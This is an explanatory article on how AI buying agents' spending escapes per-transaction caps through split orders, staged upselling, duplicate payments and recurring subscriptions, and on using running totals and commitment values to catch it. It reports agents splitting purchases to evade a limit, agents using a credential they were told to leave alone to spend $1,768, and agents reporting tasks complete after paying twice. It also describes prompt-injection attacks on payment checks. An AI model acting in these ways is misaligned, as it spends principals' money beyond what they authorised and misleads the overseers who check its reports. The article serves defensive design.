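# How split and recurring charges get past per-transaction spending caps on AI agents

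## What a per-transaction cap checks and what it leaves open

A buying agent is software, built on a large language model, that negotiates and makes purchases for someone else. The principal is the person or organization whose money it spends, and the counterparty is the other side of a deal, usually a seller or the seller's own agent. Some firms now issue virtual cards for these agents, and others give them digital currency wallets from which they pay for data one web request at a time. NatWest, Bank of America and other lenders have warned of dangers that include purchases exceeding the shopper's instructions, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*.

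A principal who lets an agent buy without asking each time will usually want a spending limit. The simplest is a per-transaction cap, the most the agent may spend in one deal. A limit checker, which is ordinary deterministic software separate from the language model, enforces the cap by approving or refusing each proposed payment. Suppose a company lets its agent buy office supplies, software and small services. The agent can close deals of up to $500 on its own, and larger ones go to a manager. The company expects to spend about $1,500 a month this way.

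A per-transaction cap checks only the amount of each purchase. According to *Issuing for agents*, a developer guide from the payments provider Stripe, each purchase attempt on an agent's card produces a request with the amount, the merchant's name, category and location, and any labels the company attached to the card, such as an order number. The company's software has two seconds by default to answer before the card's standing rules decide. The guide's sample request is for $99, to a supplier. The company's $500 cap would allow that payment even if the same supplier had collected $99 an hour earlier and forty times before that.

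### Why the limit sits outside the language model

An agent does not always follow a $500 limit that the company writes into its instructions to avoid adding extra software, because a language model's output depends on all the text in front of it. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often models break such limits, though it tested them as sellers. The models had to keep the price above their own cost, and the worst of the frontier models sold below it in 38.3% of episodes. A 30-billion-parameter model trained for the task never did so in 256 episodes, so training helps. Still, a model with a true failure rate of about 1% could complete 256 episodes without a failure, and at that rate an agent that makes hundreds of purchases a month would sometimes exceed its limit.

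Prompt injection makes the problem worse. An attacker plants text in something an agent reads, such as a product page or an invoice, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, warns that injection can lead an agent to reveal or misuse the payment credentials it holds. Adding a second model to check the agent's payments introduces the same weakness. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses a payment protocol built on mandates (signed digital records of what a principal has authorized) and describes an attack on a deployment in which a language model compares each draft authorization with the user's request. The merchant claimed in its terms that a $50 purchase might need a limit of up to $80. The checking model, whose rules had drifted from the original ones, approved the $80 maximum.

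A per-transaction cap compares two numbers, and the surrounding text cannot change the result. In *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, Amazon Web Services explains that it chose its design for this reason, since prompt injection cannot lift a cap that the model does not enforce. Fireblocks, which runs wallets for digital assets, puts its spending limits in the service that signs payments, not in its payment agent, so they hold even if an attacker takes over the machine running the agent.

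The guarantee covers only the comparison between the price and the cap, not the accuracy of either number. If the model reports the price to the limit checker, or can edit the cap of 500, someone can persuade it to report a lower price or raise the cap. The checker therefore has to take the amount from the payment request itself, and the cap has to be stored where the agent can't change it.

### What the cap adds up to

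Call the cap *c*, and suppose the limit checker approves *n* deals for the amounts *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. No amount is larger than *c*, so

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *n* × *c*

and nothing tighter follows from the cap alone, because every deal could come in at exactly *c*. With *c* at $500, three deals a month stay within the $1,500 that the company expects to spend. One deal each working day allows about $10,500. Ten a day allow $150,000 over thirty days, a hundred times the expectation, and the limit checker would refuse none of them. Pick any budget *B*, however large: at the full cap, any number of deals above *B*/*c* exceeds it. A cap with no limit on the count or the sum therefore bounds nothing over time.

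The company did have a value of *n* in mind when it chose $500, probably three large orders a month or a dozen small ones. That was a fair guess for a human buyer, who has other work to do and would notice the fortieth order, but nobody put it into the software. Agents can also make too many small payments for people to check. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, measured a median agent payment of $0.007 on one vendor's system and put the cost of a single human review at 143 times that. A person can reasonably check a $500 order, but nobody will check payments of under a cent, and a $500 cap, some 70,000 times the median, would never refuse one.

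Lowering the cap does not bound total spending. With a $100 cap, three hundred deals a month still allow $30,000, and the company's manager has to approve every $300 printer. Limiting the agent to three deals under a $500 cap does bound the total, at $1,500, but it also blocks a fourth purchase of $20, which is a false decline (the refusal of a legitimate purchase). Since the company cares about total spending, the limit should apply to the total.

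Even if a company sets only a per-transaction cap, the agent's total spending is still limited by the funds or credit line behind it. Fireblocks describes the balance of an agent's wallet as a hard ceiling on what the agent can ever spend. But the company may never have chosen that amount as a limit.

A card charge can exceed *c* even after the checker approves it, because the seller may charge a different amount from the one approved. In an example from Stripe's guide, a purchase authorized for $75 settles at $92.

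### Stateless and stateful checks

A per-transaction cap is a stateless check, meaning it evaluates each payment without using information from earlier ones. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) compares it with a stateful rule, using the example of agents that transfer credits for a team. The stateless rule denies any transfer above 10 credits and needs only the amount in the request. The stateful rule adds that amount to the team's spending over the past 24 hours and denies the transfer if the total exceeds the team's limit. This requires reading a record that changes with every payment.

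For the company, that record would be a running total. If the total is $1,380 late in the month and the agent proposes a $200 deal, the $500 per-transaction cap would allow it, but a $1,500 monthly limit would block it because the new total would be $1,580.

AWS built the policy checks in its agent platform to be stateless, meaning that they don't take earlier actions into account, and has since added rules that track an agent's total spending over a session. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) explains that without such tracking, an agent can place a series of orders that are each under the approval threshold, whatever they add up to. Other designs check both the individual amount and the running total on every payment. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent spending, lists eight checks, starting with the per-transaction amount and ending with the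 rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) applies the same idea to losses on blockchain trades, limiting both the loss on each batch of operations and the combined loss over a session. In a small simulation in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), models were told to evade a limit of 500. A stateless rule let split transfers through for most models, while a check on the cumulative sum stopped them all.

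Srivastava and Paul list the advantages of stateless checks, which need no data store, can decide immediately, and can safely refuse a payment when information is missing. Checks that use history need a store and have little data at first. They cannot refuse a payment just because an agent has no history, since every new customer has none, and a patient counterparty can slowly shift their baseline for normal behavior. These objections are serious for a check that learns an agent's habits, but they mostly don't apply to a running total, which starts at zero, has no baseline to shift, and can refuse a payment if the record is unavailable. The remaining difficulty is keeping the record correct.

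### Three causes of the same pattern

Suppose the company's records show five payments of about $450 to one supplier in a week. Each payment was within the per-transaction cap, but together they total about $2,250, which is 50% more than the expected spending for the whole month. Quite different events could have produced these payments.

The supplier may have shaped its offers to fit the cap, which it can learn from the agent's own messages or work out from which quotes succeed. Buyers' agents make this easier. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that agents with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget, rather than keep haggling. A seller can also ask for payment again. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, had 12 current models buy data from simulated sellers, some of which requested a second payment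 for something the agent had already bought. The agents paid again in 52 of 108 such encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine. The sums were tiny and the sellers were not working around a cap, so the result measures only readiness to pay twice. But a supplier who wanted five payments of $450 would need little more than that readiness, and checking the supplier's identity would not help, because the supplier is who it claims to be.

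Someone may also have manipulated the agent through text it read. That person need not be the supplier, and each purchase can look sensible on its own. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), an attack of this sort corrupted 68 shopping carts by steering agents to a product that met the user's request but cost more than the cheapest match. A $500 cap would not catch this if the more expensive product cost less than $500. The experiment examined only which product the agent chose. The same kind of manipulation could also lead to extra orders, which the cap would miss if each were under $500.

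The remaining possibility is that the agent splits a purchase on its own. For example, it is told to buy a $2,250 piece of equipment, the cap blocks the order, and it buys the equipment in five parts. Banking law calls it structuring when people split transactions to stay under a reporting threshold. There is less evidence that agents split purchases unprompted than there is for the other two causes. Improvado, a software vendor, has described a similar case in which its agents hit a blocker one night, found a working credential in their environment and used it to spend $1,768, although their prompt told them to leave it alone. This is one company's account of its own system, and the agents got around a prohibition rather than a price cap. But it does show that agents can work around a restriction to complete a task without an attacker involved.

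The company's next step depends on the cause. It might drop the supplier, clean up what the agent reads, or give the agent a proper way to ask for more than $500. A limit on the sum of the charges stops the spending in each case, even before anyone knows the cause.

### Innocent look-alikes

Repeated charges are often legitimate or the result of a glitch, such as software retrying a failed payment. In the traffic that Srivastava and Paul generated from production measurements, 20.3% of settlements fail, 70% of those failures lead to a retry, and 65% of the retries cause a double payment because they do not reuse the first attempt's identifier, so about 9% of payments lead to an accidental duplicate. Their duplicate-charge detector flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which money went out twice with no adversary present, but it could not distinguish these from deliberate double charging. Telling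 a double charge from two real purchases of the same thing requires a label that ties each payment to the need it was meant to serve, because amount, service and timing are not enough.

A supplier with half an order in stock may ship and charge in two parts. An office that buys the same toner every two weeks makes a series of equal payments to one seller. Travel normally involves several purchases, and PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* uses the example of a holiday with a $3,000 budget, which an agent can spread over several charges without asking again. The company using the agent can look up what it asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that the bank, however, may see what the agent spent without seeing what the customer authorized.

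A rule that refused every repeated payment would produce many false declines. Adding the payments up is less drastic, and the total should include accidental duplicates, because money sent twice by a retry has still left the account.

### What the cap still does well

The company should keep its $500 cap. If the agent misreads a quantity and orders a hundred chairs instead of one, or accepts a quote with a misplaced decimal point, the cap blocks the purchase. With only a monthly limit, one bad purchase could use up the whole $1,500. The cap also works the same way on every payment, requires no record of earlier ones, and stays reliable when several agents buy at once, unlike a carelessly kept running total. Anyone who wants more than $500 has to collect it in several charges, and each charge leaves a record that another check can count. Stripe's sample settings put both kinds of limit on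 one card, $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month.

Spending can still get past the cap in two ways. Several transactions can each be approved while their total far exceeds what the principal meant to allow, or a single approval can lead to charges that fall due later.

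## Split orders and staged upselling

Suppose a company needs twelve monitors, and the agent finds them at $150 each, or $1,800 in all. That exceeds the agent's $500 limit per transaction, so a single order would go to the manager. Instead, the agent places four orders of three monitors, each totaling $450. The limit checker compares each order with the limit separately and approves all four.

The company gets the twelve monitors it asked for, so it may not notice a problem. But it has spent $1,800 in a month when it expected to spend $1,500 on everything, and the manager never got to decide. She might have asked whether all twelve people needed a new monitor, or negotiated a discount for the larger order. If she could have got 5% off, splitting the order cost the company $90, plus any extra shipping.

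Each of the four payment requests looks complete on its own. They belong together because the company asked for twelve monitors in a single request, which the limit checker never receives. Separate payments like these, which serve one need or belong to one deal, are called linked purchases.

### Ways to divide a purchase

Quantity is only one way to divide a purchase. Every payment in this table is under the $500 cap.

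| Divided by | What the limit checker approves | What the company pays | What reveals the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Four orders of three monitors, $450 each | $1,800 | The request for twelve |
| Components | A server case for $480, memory for $450, disks for $370 | $1,300 | The parts list for one server |
| Time | One $450 monitor order a week for four weeks | $1,800 | The date of the original request |
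| Seller name | Two $450 orders from each of two trading names | $1,800 | A shared bank account or tax number |
| Buying agent or account | One $450 order from each of four departments' agents | $1,800 | A shared request or delivery address |
| Payment method | $450 by card and $450 from a digital wallet | $900 | The order number |

Some of these splits also get past simple checks that look at earlier payments. A search for repeated orders of the same product would miss the server, because its case, memory and disks are all different products. If the agent orders two monitors on March 31 and two on April 1, spending is only $900 in each month, within a $1,500 monthly limit. If it buys from four unrelated shops, the payments have no seller in common, and only the company's request connects them.

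A split across agents can happen without anyone intending it. If the company told four departments to order their share of the twelve monitors, and each department's agent kept its own running total, each total would reach $450. Splitting by payment method can be innocent too. In one test task from *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), a simulated shopper with no spending rule to evade asks whether a store's agent can split the payment for an order with another card. If not, the shopper looks for ways to make the order cheaper.

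An order can also be split across agents and sellers at the same time. If two agents each buy three monitors from each of two sellers, a checker that keeps a separate total for each agent-seller pair will record $450 for each pair.

A language model could read all the orders and look for links between them, but its judgment may be unreliable. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, where models had instructions to split transfers or change the spending limit, a language model judge was right between 43.3% and 100% of the time, depending on the model tested. It also took about 15 seconds per decision, while the core calculation of the cumulative-sum check took less than a millisecond.

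### A $420 licence that costs $1,150

Staged upselling means selling a low-priced first item and then add-ons that the first purchase makes hard to refuse. Suppose the company asks its agent for scheduling software. One seller offers a licence for $420, the lowest price the agent finds, and the limit checker approves it. The seller then says its own technician must install the software, for $180. Once the software is running, the seller offers a $240 warranty. The staff struggle to use the software, so the agent books training for $310.

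The limit checker has approved four payments, none above $420. The company has paid $1,150 in total, more than two and a half times the price that led the agent to choose this seller. A single quote for $1,150 would have gone to the manager.

The company knew from the start that it wanted twelve monitors, but it may not have known that the software would need three more purchases. Those three depend on the software purchase, because the company would not pay for installation, a warranty or training for software it didn't own.

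Each add-on can look reasonable when the agent considers it alone. The $420 licence is useless without the $180 installation. A $240 warranty sounds prudent when the company has just spent $600, although it pays off only if the chance of losing the whole $600 is above 40%. The $840 already spent may then do the company little good without $310 of training.

The agent can even reason correctly at every step and still overspend. Suppose a rival sells the same four things together for $900.

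| Point in the sale | Already paid | Still to pay this seller | Price of starting again with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | $0 | $1,150 | $900 |
| After the licence | $420 | $730 | $900 |
| After installation | $600 | $550 | $900 |
| After the warranty | $840 | $310 | $900 |

Before the first payment, the rival is $250 cheaper. Once the company has paid a non-refundable $420, finishing with the first seller costs another $730 and switching costs $900, so the agent should stay. The mistake came before that payment, when the first seller's $420 licence was compared with the rival's $900 package.

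More generally, call the first price *p*, the later charges *F* and the rival's full price *R*. The buyer overpays, and is still right not to switch, whenever

*F* < *R* < *p* + *F*

If the agent learns all the later charges right after the first purchase, the overpayment, *p* + *F* − *R*, has to be less than *p*, because otherwise switching would be cheaper. But if the seller reveals the add-ons one at a time and the agent assumes each is the last, the overpayment has no such limit. Each add-on only has to cost less than starting again and less than the per-transaction cap, and neither condition limits the number of add-ons.

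A limit on the total would eventually stop this, but perhaps at a bad moment. With a $1,000 limit for the whole software project, the checker would approve the first three payments and refuse the one for training, so the company would have spent $840 on software its staff couldn't use.

The agent would do better to compare whole packages before paying for anything. It can ask each seller for the price of the licence and everything the company needs to use it. It would then see that the rival's package costs $900 rather than $1,150, choose it, and send that purchase to the manager.

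Getting the full price early also changes how sellers compete. Economists call revealing a price in parts "drip pricing." *Nested search* (2026) models a rule that forbids sellers from charging more at the second stage than they announced at the first. Under this rule, the first price is binding, so sellers compete on it while buyers can still easily go elsewhere. A company can get some of the same effect by asking for a written package price that the seller agrees not to raise.

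*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well merchants' sites serve buying agents, describes a US rule that has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to state total prices since May 2025. The advertised total can still leave out government charges and shipping, so an agent may be unable to tell whether the purchase fits a budget. However, an agent can follow an instruction to stop whenever it cannot put an upper bound on the total.

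### How people respond to a sale in stages

People who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this research to work by Freedman and Fraser in 1966. In low-ball selling, the seller gets the buyer to agree to an attractive price and then raises it. Research cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* similarly found that buyers tended to keep a choice they had made on a low base price after they saw the full price with fees. Revealing fees late also led people to buy more, and to buy higher-quality items.

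The $420 software licence could influence people in two ways. It is a small first request, and it makes the whole project look cheap.

### Whether language models throw good money after bad

The sunk-cost fallacy is letting a sunk cost, meaning money or effort that can't be recovered, influence what to do next. An agent with this bias would be an even easier target for staged upselling, since it might keep paying after switching had become the better choice. Experiments testing language models for this bias have had mixed results.

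Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic experiment in which people keep funding a failing project, especially if they chose it themselves. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, invest $10 million in one of two company divisions and later divide another $20 million between them. On average, the model gave the division it had first chosen $14.41 million if that division had done well and $4.65 million if it had done badly. If someone else had chosen the failing division, the model gave it $5.18 million. So responsibility for a failure made the model slightly less willing to continue, whereas it makes people more willing.

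When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they kept backing the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one had the final say and the other only advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. It gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million investment. That prompt gave the character personal reasons to protect the division, so the result may reflect role-play more than sunk costs. The result for equal partners is more relevant to purchasing, because a company might add a second agent to discuss each add-on and assume this makes the decision safer.

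Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The test compared how often the model continued a project with and without earlier spending. In the human studies that Bose used as a baseline, people were about 35 percentage points more likely to continue after earlier spending. The result for the model held whether or not the prompt named the experiment, and in both textbook and newly invented scenarios. Bose tested only one model, but also cites a separate study of eight models that found weak to negligible effects.

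Agents have shown more persistence in tests that measure it over many steps. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents research questions along with a record of ten earlier search steps. The steps either followed a dead end or were neutral and about as long. Eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy after the dead end. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them, including 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop.

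The agents were searching, not buying, and the steps cost them nothing. Xiao and Yu also found no detectable difference between agents told that the earlier work was their own and agents told that someone else had done it. This makes it less likely that the agents were trying to justify past choices, as people do. The content of the history seems to matter more than who did the work. If the same is true of purchases, a second agent that reads the whole conversation with the software seller may be led to the same decision as the first. It might do better if it saw only the company's need, the total price and the rival offers.

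Models also differ widely. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game that researchers designed to study the sunk-cost fallacy in people. In this game, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck with their goals about as much as people did, while other models were far from the human average.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to an actual upsell. Eighteen models each ran a simulated online store for a year, five times. Some suppliers refused to sell anything until the agent paid a ¥1,000 membership fee, and the low member prices they promised never came. The agents paid the fee only three times in 90 runs. GPT-5.5 received the offer from one supplier in January and again in September, but never ordered from it.

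That is encouraging, but the benchmark did not record refusals, so nobody can calculate how often agents refused the fee when offered it. The fee also came before the first purchase, when walking away cost nothing, whereas the add-ons in the software example come afterwards. The models were not good at avoiding bad suppliers in general, either. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money of the eighteen but ranked 16th at keeping its spending away from fraudulent suppliers.

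This evidence suggests that a model deciding alone about money often ignores sunk costs, while a long history or a discussion with another model can make it more persistent. But a company shouldn't expect a less biased model to solve staged upselling, because the agent in the $900 comparison had no bias.

### Paying twice with no attacker

An agent can also overspend by accidentally repeating a payment. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through Venmo. The first payment went through, but the app returned an error. In one run the agent checked its payment history, found the $200 and moved on, but in another it sent the money again before checking.

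The second $200 payment emptied the Venmo balance, so the agent paid the last coworker with the user's card. The task's automatic grading missed the mistake because it checked only that each coworker had received a $200 payment. A per-transaction cap would also miss it, because it checks only the amount of each payment.

Checking whether an action went through before retrying it does not always prevent duplicates. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in a simulated office where agents had to charge customers, send emails and carry out other tasks exactly once. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the frontier models checked and repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases. Duplicates occurred in 56% of cases when the original request was still on its way, because the agent looked for the action, found nothing and tried again before the first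 request arrived. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of cases, and the agent received no error that might have prompted it to check.

Those figures overstate the risk for a well-designed payment service. The simulated billing service could recognize a repeated request by an identifier attached to it, and on services with this feature the frontier models duplicated only 1.5% of actions after a fault. However, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one version of a checkout protocol accepts a complete request without such an identifier. In the paper's mathematical model, repeating that request can repeat both the payment and the order.

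The company can't rely on the agent to report the problem either. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

All of these payments took place in tests, and no agent in those tests split an order to get under a cap. The case for counting split orders therefore rests on how easily they pass a per-transaction cap.

### What to add up

Adding up all payments for the same request would give $1,800 for the monitors, however the agent divided the order, and $1,150 for the software. It would also reveal the double payment, because the agent sent $1,800 when the eight coworkers should have received $1,600 in total. The label that links each payment to its request has to come from the company's records, because an agent that writes its own labels could give every order a new one.

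Adding up charges by counterparty requires no such label. The total would show that one software seller had collected $1,150, even if the agent described the training as a separate project. But this method would not combine the charges for monitors bought from four unrelated shops, and it would combine charges from two trading names of one business only if the company knew who owned them.

A per-period total counts everything the company spends in a day or a month, regardless of purpose or seller. It would include the monitors from all four shops if the orders fell within the same period. It would not combine the software payments if the training came two months after the licence. It also can't be used to tell which payments belong to the same purchase.

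Whichever total the company uses has to cover all its agents, accounts and payment methods. Otherwise a purchase split among them will show up as several small totals.

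## Subscriptions, deferred payments and other later charges

Suppose the agent subscribes the company to a design tool that costs $1 for the first month and $199 for each of the next eleven. The limit checker approves the $1 request at sign-up. Over the year the company pays $2,190, though each charge is well below the $500 cap.

Here the agent makes one purchase, rather than the several needed to split an order, and the seller then charges the stored card every month. If that card sends each purchase attempt to the company's own software, as Stripe's cards for agents do, the checker receives twelve requests and approves them all. If the seller instead collects by direct debit or bills the accounts department, the checker may receive only the request for $1.

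Refusing a later charge stops the payment but doesn't end the contract. The company may still owe the money, and the seller can add a late fee or cut off the service. A deal like this therefore needs to be checked before the agent agrees to it.

### How one approval leads to later charges

American regulators call an offer a "negative option" when the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to a charge. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* gives the examples of regular deliveries of bottled water, magazine subscriptions that renew when they expire, and free trials that turn into paid plans. Other deals lead to later charges because the buyer has agreed to pay in parts or according to use.

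| Kind of deal | Due at sign-up | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $49 | $49 a month until someone cancels |
| Free or cheap trial | $0 or $1 | The full price once the trial ends |
| Automatic renewal | $480 for a year | Another $480 every year |
| Introductory price | $20 for the first month | $20 a month for five months, then $60 a month |
| Metered billing | $10 | A bill that depends on use |
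| Instalments | $200 | Five more payments of $200 |
| Deposit | $450 | A balance of $1,350 in 60 days |
| Contract with an early-termination fee | $40 | $40 a month for 23 months, or half of what remains for leaving early |

A free trial may produce no payment request, so the checker has nothing to refuse. With metered billing, the agent can run up the bill through its own usage. If a data service charges one cent per request and bills monthly, 2,000 requests cost $20, but a faulty loop that makes ten requests a second costs $8,640 a day.

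A renewal can also change the price. Mondaq's *The DMCCA* (2026) reports that from January 2025 Microsoft gave existing subscribers to its 365 software free access to new features for the rest of their term, then moved them to a more expensive plan unless they cancelled or chose otherwise. In July 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into whether Microsoft's messages before renewal were misleading, and it had reached no conclusion when Mondaq published its account. Even if the messages were clear, an agent that checked the yearly cost against a company's spending limit at sign-up would have used the old price.

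### The commitment value of a deal

A commitment is everything the principal will owe, or can be charged, because of a deal. To compare it with a limit, the company needs a single figure. The commitment value is the amount due now, plus the charges scheduled within a stated period (the horizon), plus whatever it would cost to leave at the end of that period:

*V*(*H*) = *a*₀ + (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) + *E*(*H*)

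Here *H* is the horizon, *a*₀ is the amount due now, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the later charges that fall within the horizon, and *E*(*H*) is the exit cost.

The exit cost can decide whether a deal passes. The 24-month contract in the table costs $40 a month, with a fee of half the remaining payments for leaving early. Over a 12-month horizon, the charges come to $480, just under the company's cap. But leaving after 12 months would add a $240 fee, so the commitment value is $720. Instalments due after the horizon also belong in the exit cost, since the company owes them whether or not it still wants the product.

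The next table applies the formula to three deals with a 12-month horizon, assuming that none of them has an exit fee.

| Deal | Due now | Largest single charge | Commitment value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for the first month, then $199 for each of the next eleven | $1 | $199 | $2,190 |
| Ten separate subscriptions at $49 a month | $490 | $49 | $5,880 |
| $450 now and $1,350 in 60 days | $450 | $1,350 | $1,800 |

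The design tool's commitment value is more than four times the cap, although its first charge is almost nothing.

The ten subscriptions would fit under the cap in their first month even if they came as one bill. After that, they take up nearly a third of the $1,500 a month the company expects to spend, without the agent buying anything new. If the agent bought thirty, they would cost $1,470 a month and leave $30 for everything else.

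The deposit is different because the checker does eventually enforce the cap, refusing the $1,350 balance when it falls due. By then the company has paid $450 and agreed to pay the rest, so it must either find someone to approve the balance or break the contract and probably lose the deposit. A monthly limit of $1,500 would not have blocked either payment, since neither exceeds it. A 30-day horizon would be too short to include the balance as a scheduled charge, but the formula would still count it as an exit cost if the contract bound the company to pay.

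### Valuing a subscription with no end date

A $49 subscription that the company can cancel at any time has no set end date, so any estimate of its total cost depends on an assumption about when it will stop.

The lowest reasonable figure is what the company must pay if it cancels at once, which is $49 for this subscription and $1 for the design tool. That accurately measures what the company is legally bound to pay, but it's a poor guide to spending when nobody has the job of cancelling. It would also lead an agent to choose this subscription over a $300 permanent licence, even though the subscription costs more in total from the seventh month.

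Alternatively, the company can estimate the expected cost until someone cancels. If the chance of cancelling after each monthly payment is *q*, the expected number of payments is 1/*q*. At 10% a month, that is ten payments, or $490. This average is useful for budgeting across many subscriptions, but it is a weak limit on any one of them, because about 12% would run past twenty payments and cost more than $980. The errors don't reliably average out across many subscriptions either, because if the subscriptions run on after their only reviewer has left, they will all do so at once.

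The remaining method is to count every payment over a fixed horizon. Over twelve months, the $49 subscription costs $588, which is over the cap. This method needs no forecast of anyone's behavior, and the same terms always give the same total. It overstates the cost of a tool the company needs for only one month, which may cause a false decline. It also understates the cost of anything that runs longer than the horizon. A seller can exploit this by charging $20 a month for the first year and $60 a month afterwards, so that the subscription counts as $240 but costs $960 over two years. EU procurement rules use a 48-month horizon for service contracts with no end date, which would value the $49 subscription at $2,352.

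The fixed horizon is the safest default for a spending check. The cancel-at-once figure becomes reliable once the subscription has been cancelled. Where a seller allows it, the agent can pay for one month and turn off renewal before it reports the purchase as done, so that the company has committed only $49.

### What forgotten subscriptions earn for sellers

It is hard to tell from payment records whether people have forgotten a subscription, because a customer who keeps paying may still want it. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) got around this in *Selling Subscriptions* by studying what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card because it has expired or been lost. A subscription normally continues if the subscriber does nothing, but after a replacement the seller usually no longer has working card details, so the subscription ends unless the subscriber provides new ones. Subscribers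 therefore have to decide whether to keep the service at a time that has little to do with whether it has become better or worse.

The researchers used a large US card network's records from August 2017 to December 2021 to study ten popular subscription services, including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. In an ordinary month, the share of the original subscribers who were still paying fell by 2 percentage points on average. In the two months around a card replacement, it fell by 8 points a month. Purchases of groceries and gas on the account recovered fully after the replacement, which suggests that people had not just moved their spending to another card.

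They then fitted a model in which subscribers think about a subscription only in some months. The average chance of doing so was 18% a month, ranging from about 4% to 50% across the services. At 18%, someone who no longer wants a service makes four or five more payments before noticing. For the design tool, those payments would total about $900.

This inattention raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87% over what fully attentive customers would have paid, with increases of 14% to 230% for individual services. A second model, in which people pay attention every month but find cancelling a nuisance, gave an average increase of 120%. The card records can't separate these two explanations. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, and cite a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

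The results also show that a manager who budgets only for the time she expects to need a tool could badly underestimate its cost. For one of the ten services, the inattention model gives an average subscription of 14.2 months, against 3.9 months if customers had been fully attentive. At $49 a month, that is $696 instead of the $191 she would in effect have budgeted.

Both models take the prices and the initial subscribers as given. But if people foresee that they will forget to cancel, some won't sign up. Consistent with this, a newspaper experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain found fewer sign-ups when subscriptions renewed automatically. In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the paper, Strulov-Shlain praised its design but thought it unclear how harmful the inertia is, since that depends on why people fail to cancel.

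The study also excluded business cards. A company may forget fewer subscriptions because an accounts department reviews its bills, or more because it has dozens that nobody is responsible for. Buying agents probably make forgetting more likely. A person who signs up for a service has at least seen the sign-up page, but a manager can't remember a subscription that an agent bought without anyone telling her. The agent won't cancel it either, unless someone stores a record of the deal and restarts the agent at the right time.

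Einav and colleagues also estimated that ending subscriptions every six months unless the customer chose to continue would remove 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48% in the other. A company can apply the same rule to its own subscriptions, and more often than every six months.

Subscription charges are usually too small for a per-transaction cap to catch. Bristows' *UK government confirms new subscription contracts rules for Spring 2027* (2026) puts the UK total at almost 10 million unwanted subscriptions, costing around £1.6 billion a year, or about £13 a month each.

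### The law on subscription traps

Consumer law offers some protection, but mostly by requiring sellers to inform people and giving people time to react. The rules described here concern consumers, not software that acts for them, so we can only infer how they apply to a buying agent.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024 to make subscriptions easier to cancel. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a legally required preliminary analysis, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*. The ruling restored the original 1973 rule. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026) explains that this rule applies to product-of-the-month plans, in which a seller ships an item and bills for it unless the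 subscriber rejects it in time. The 1973 rule does not cover ordinary software subscriptions.

National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Resuscitate Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) lists other laws that still apply: state laws on automatic renewal, the federal Telemarketing Sales Rule, and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). ROSCA requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a negative option, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to amend its 1973 rule on negative options. This request precedes any proposed rule and gives sellers no new duties.

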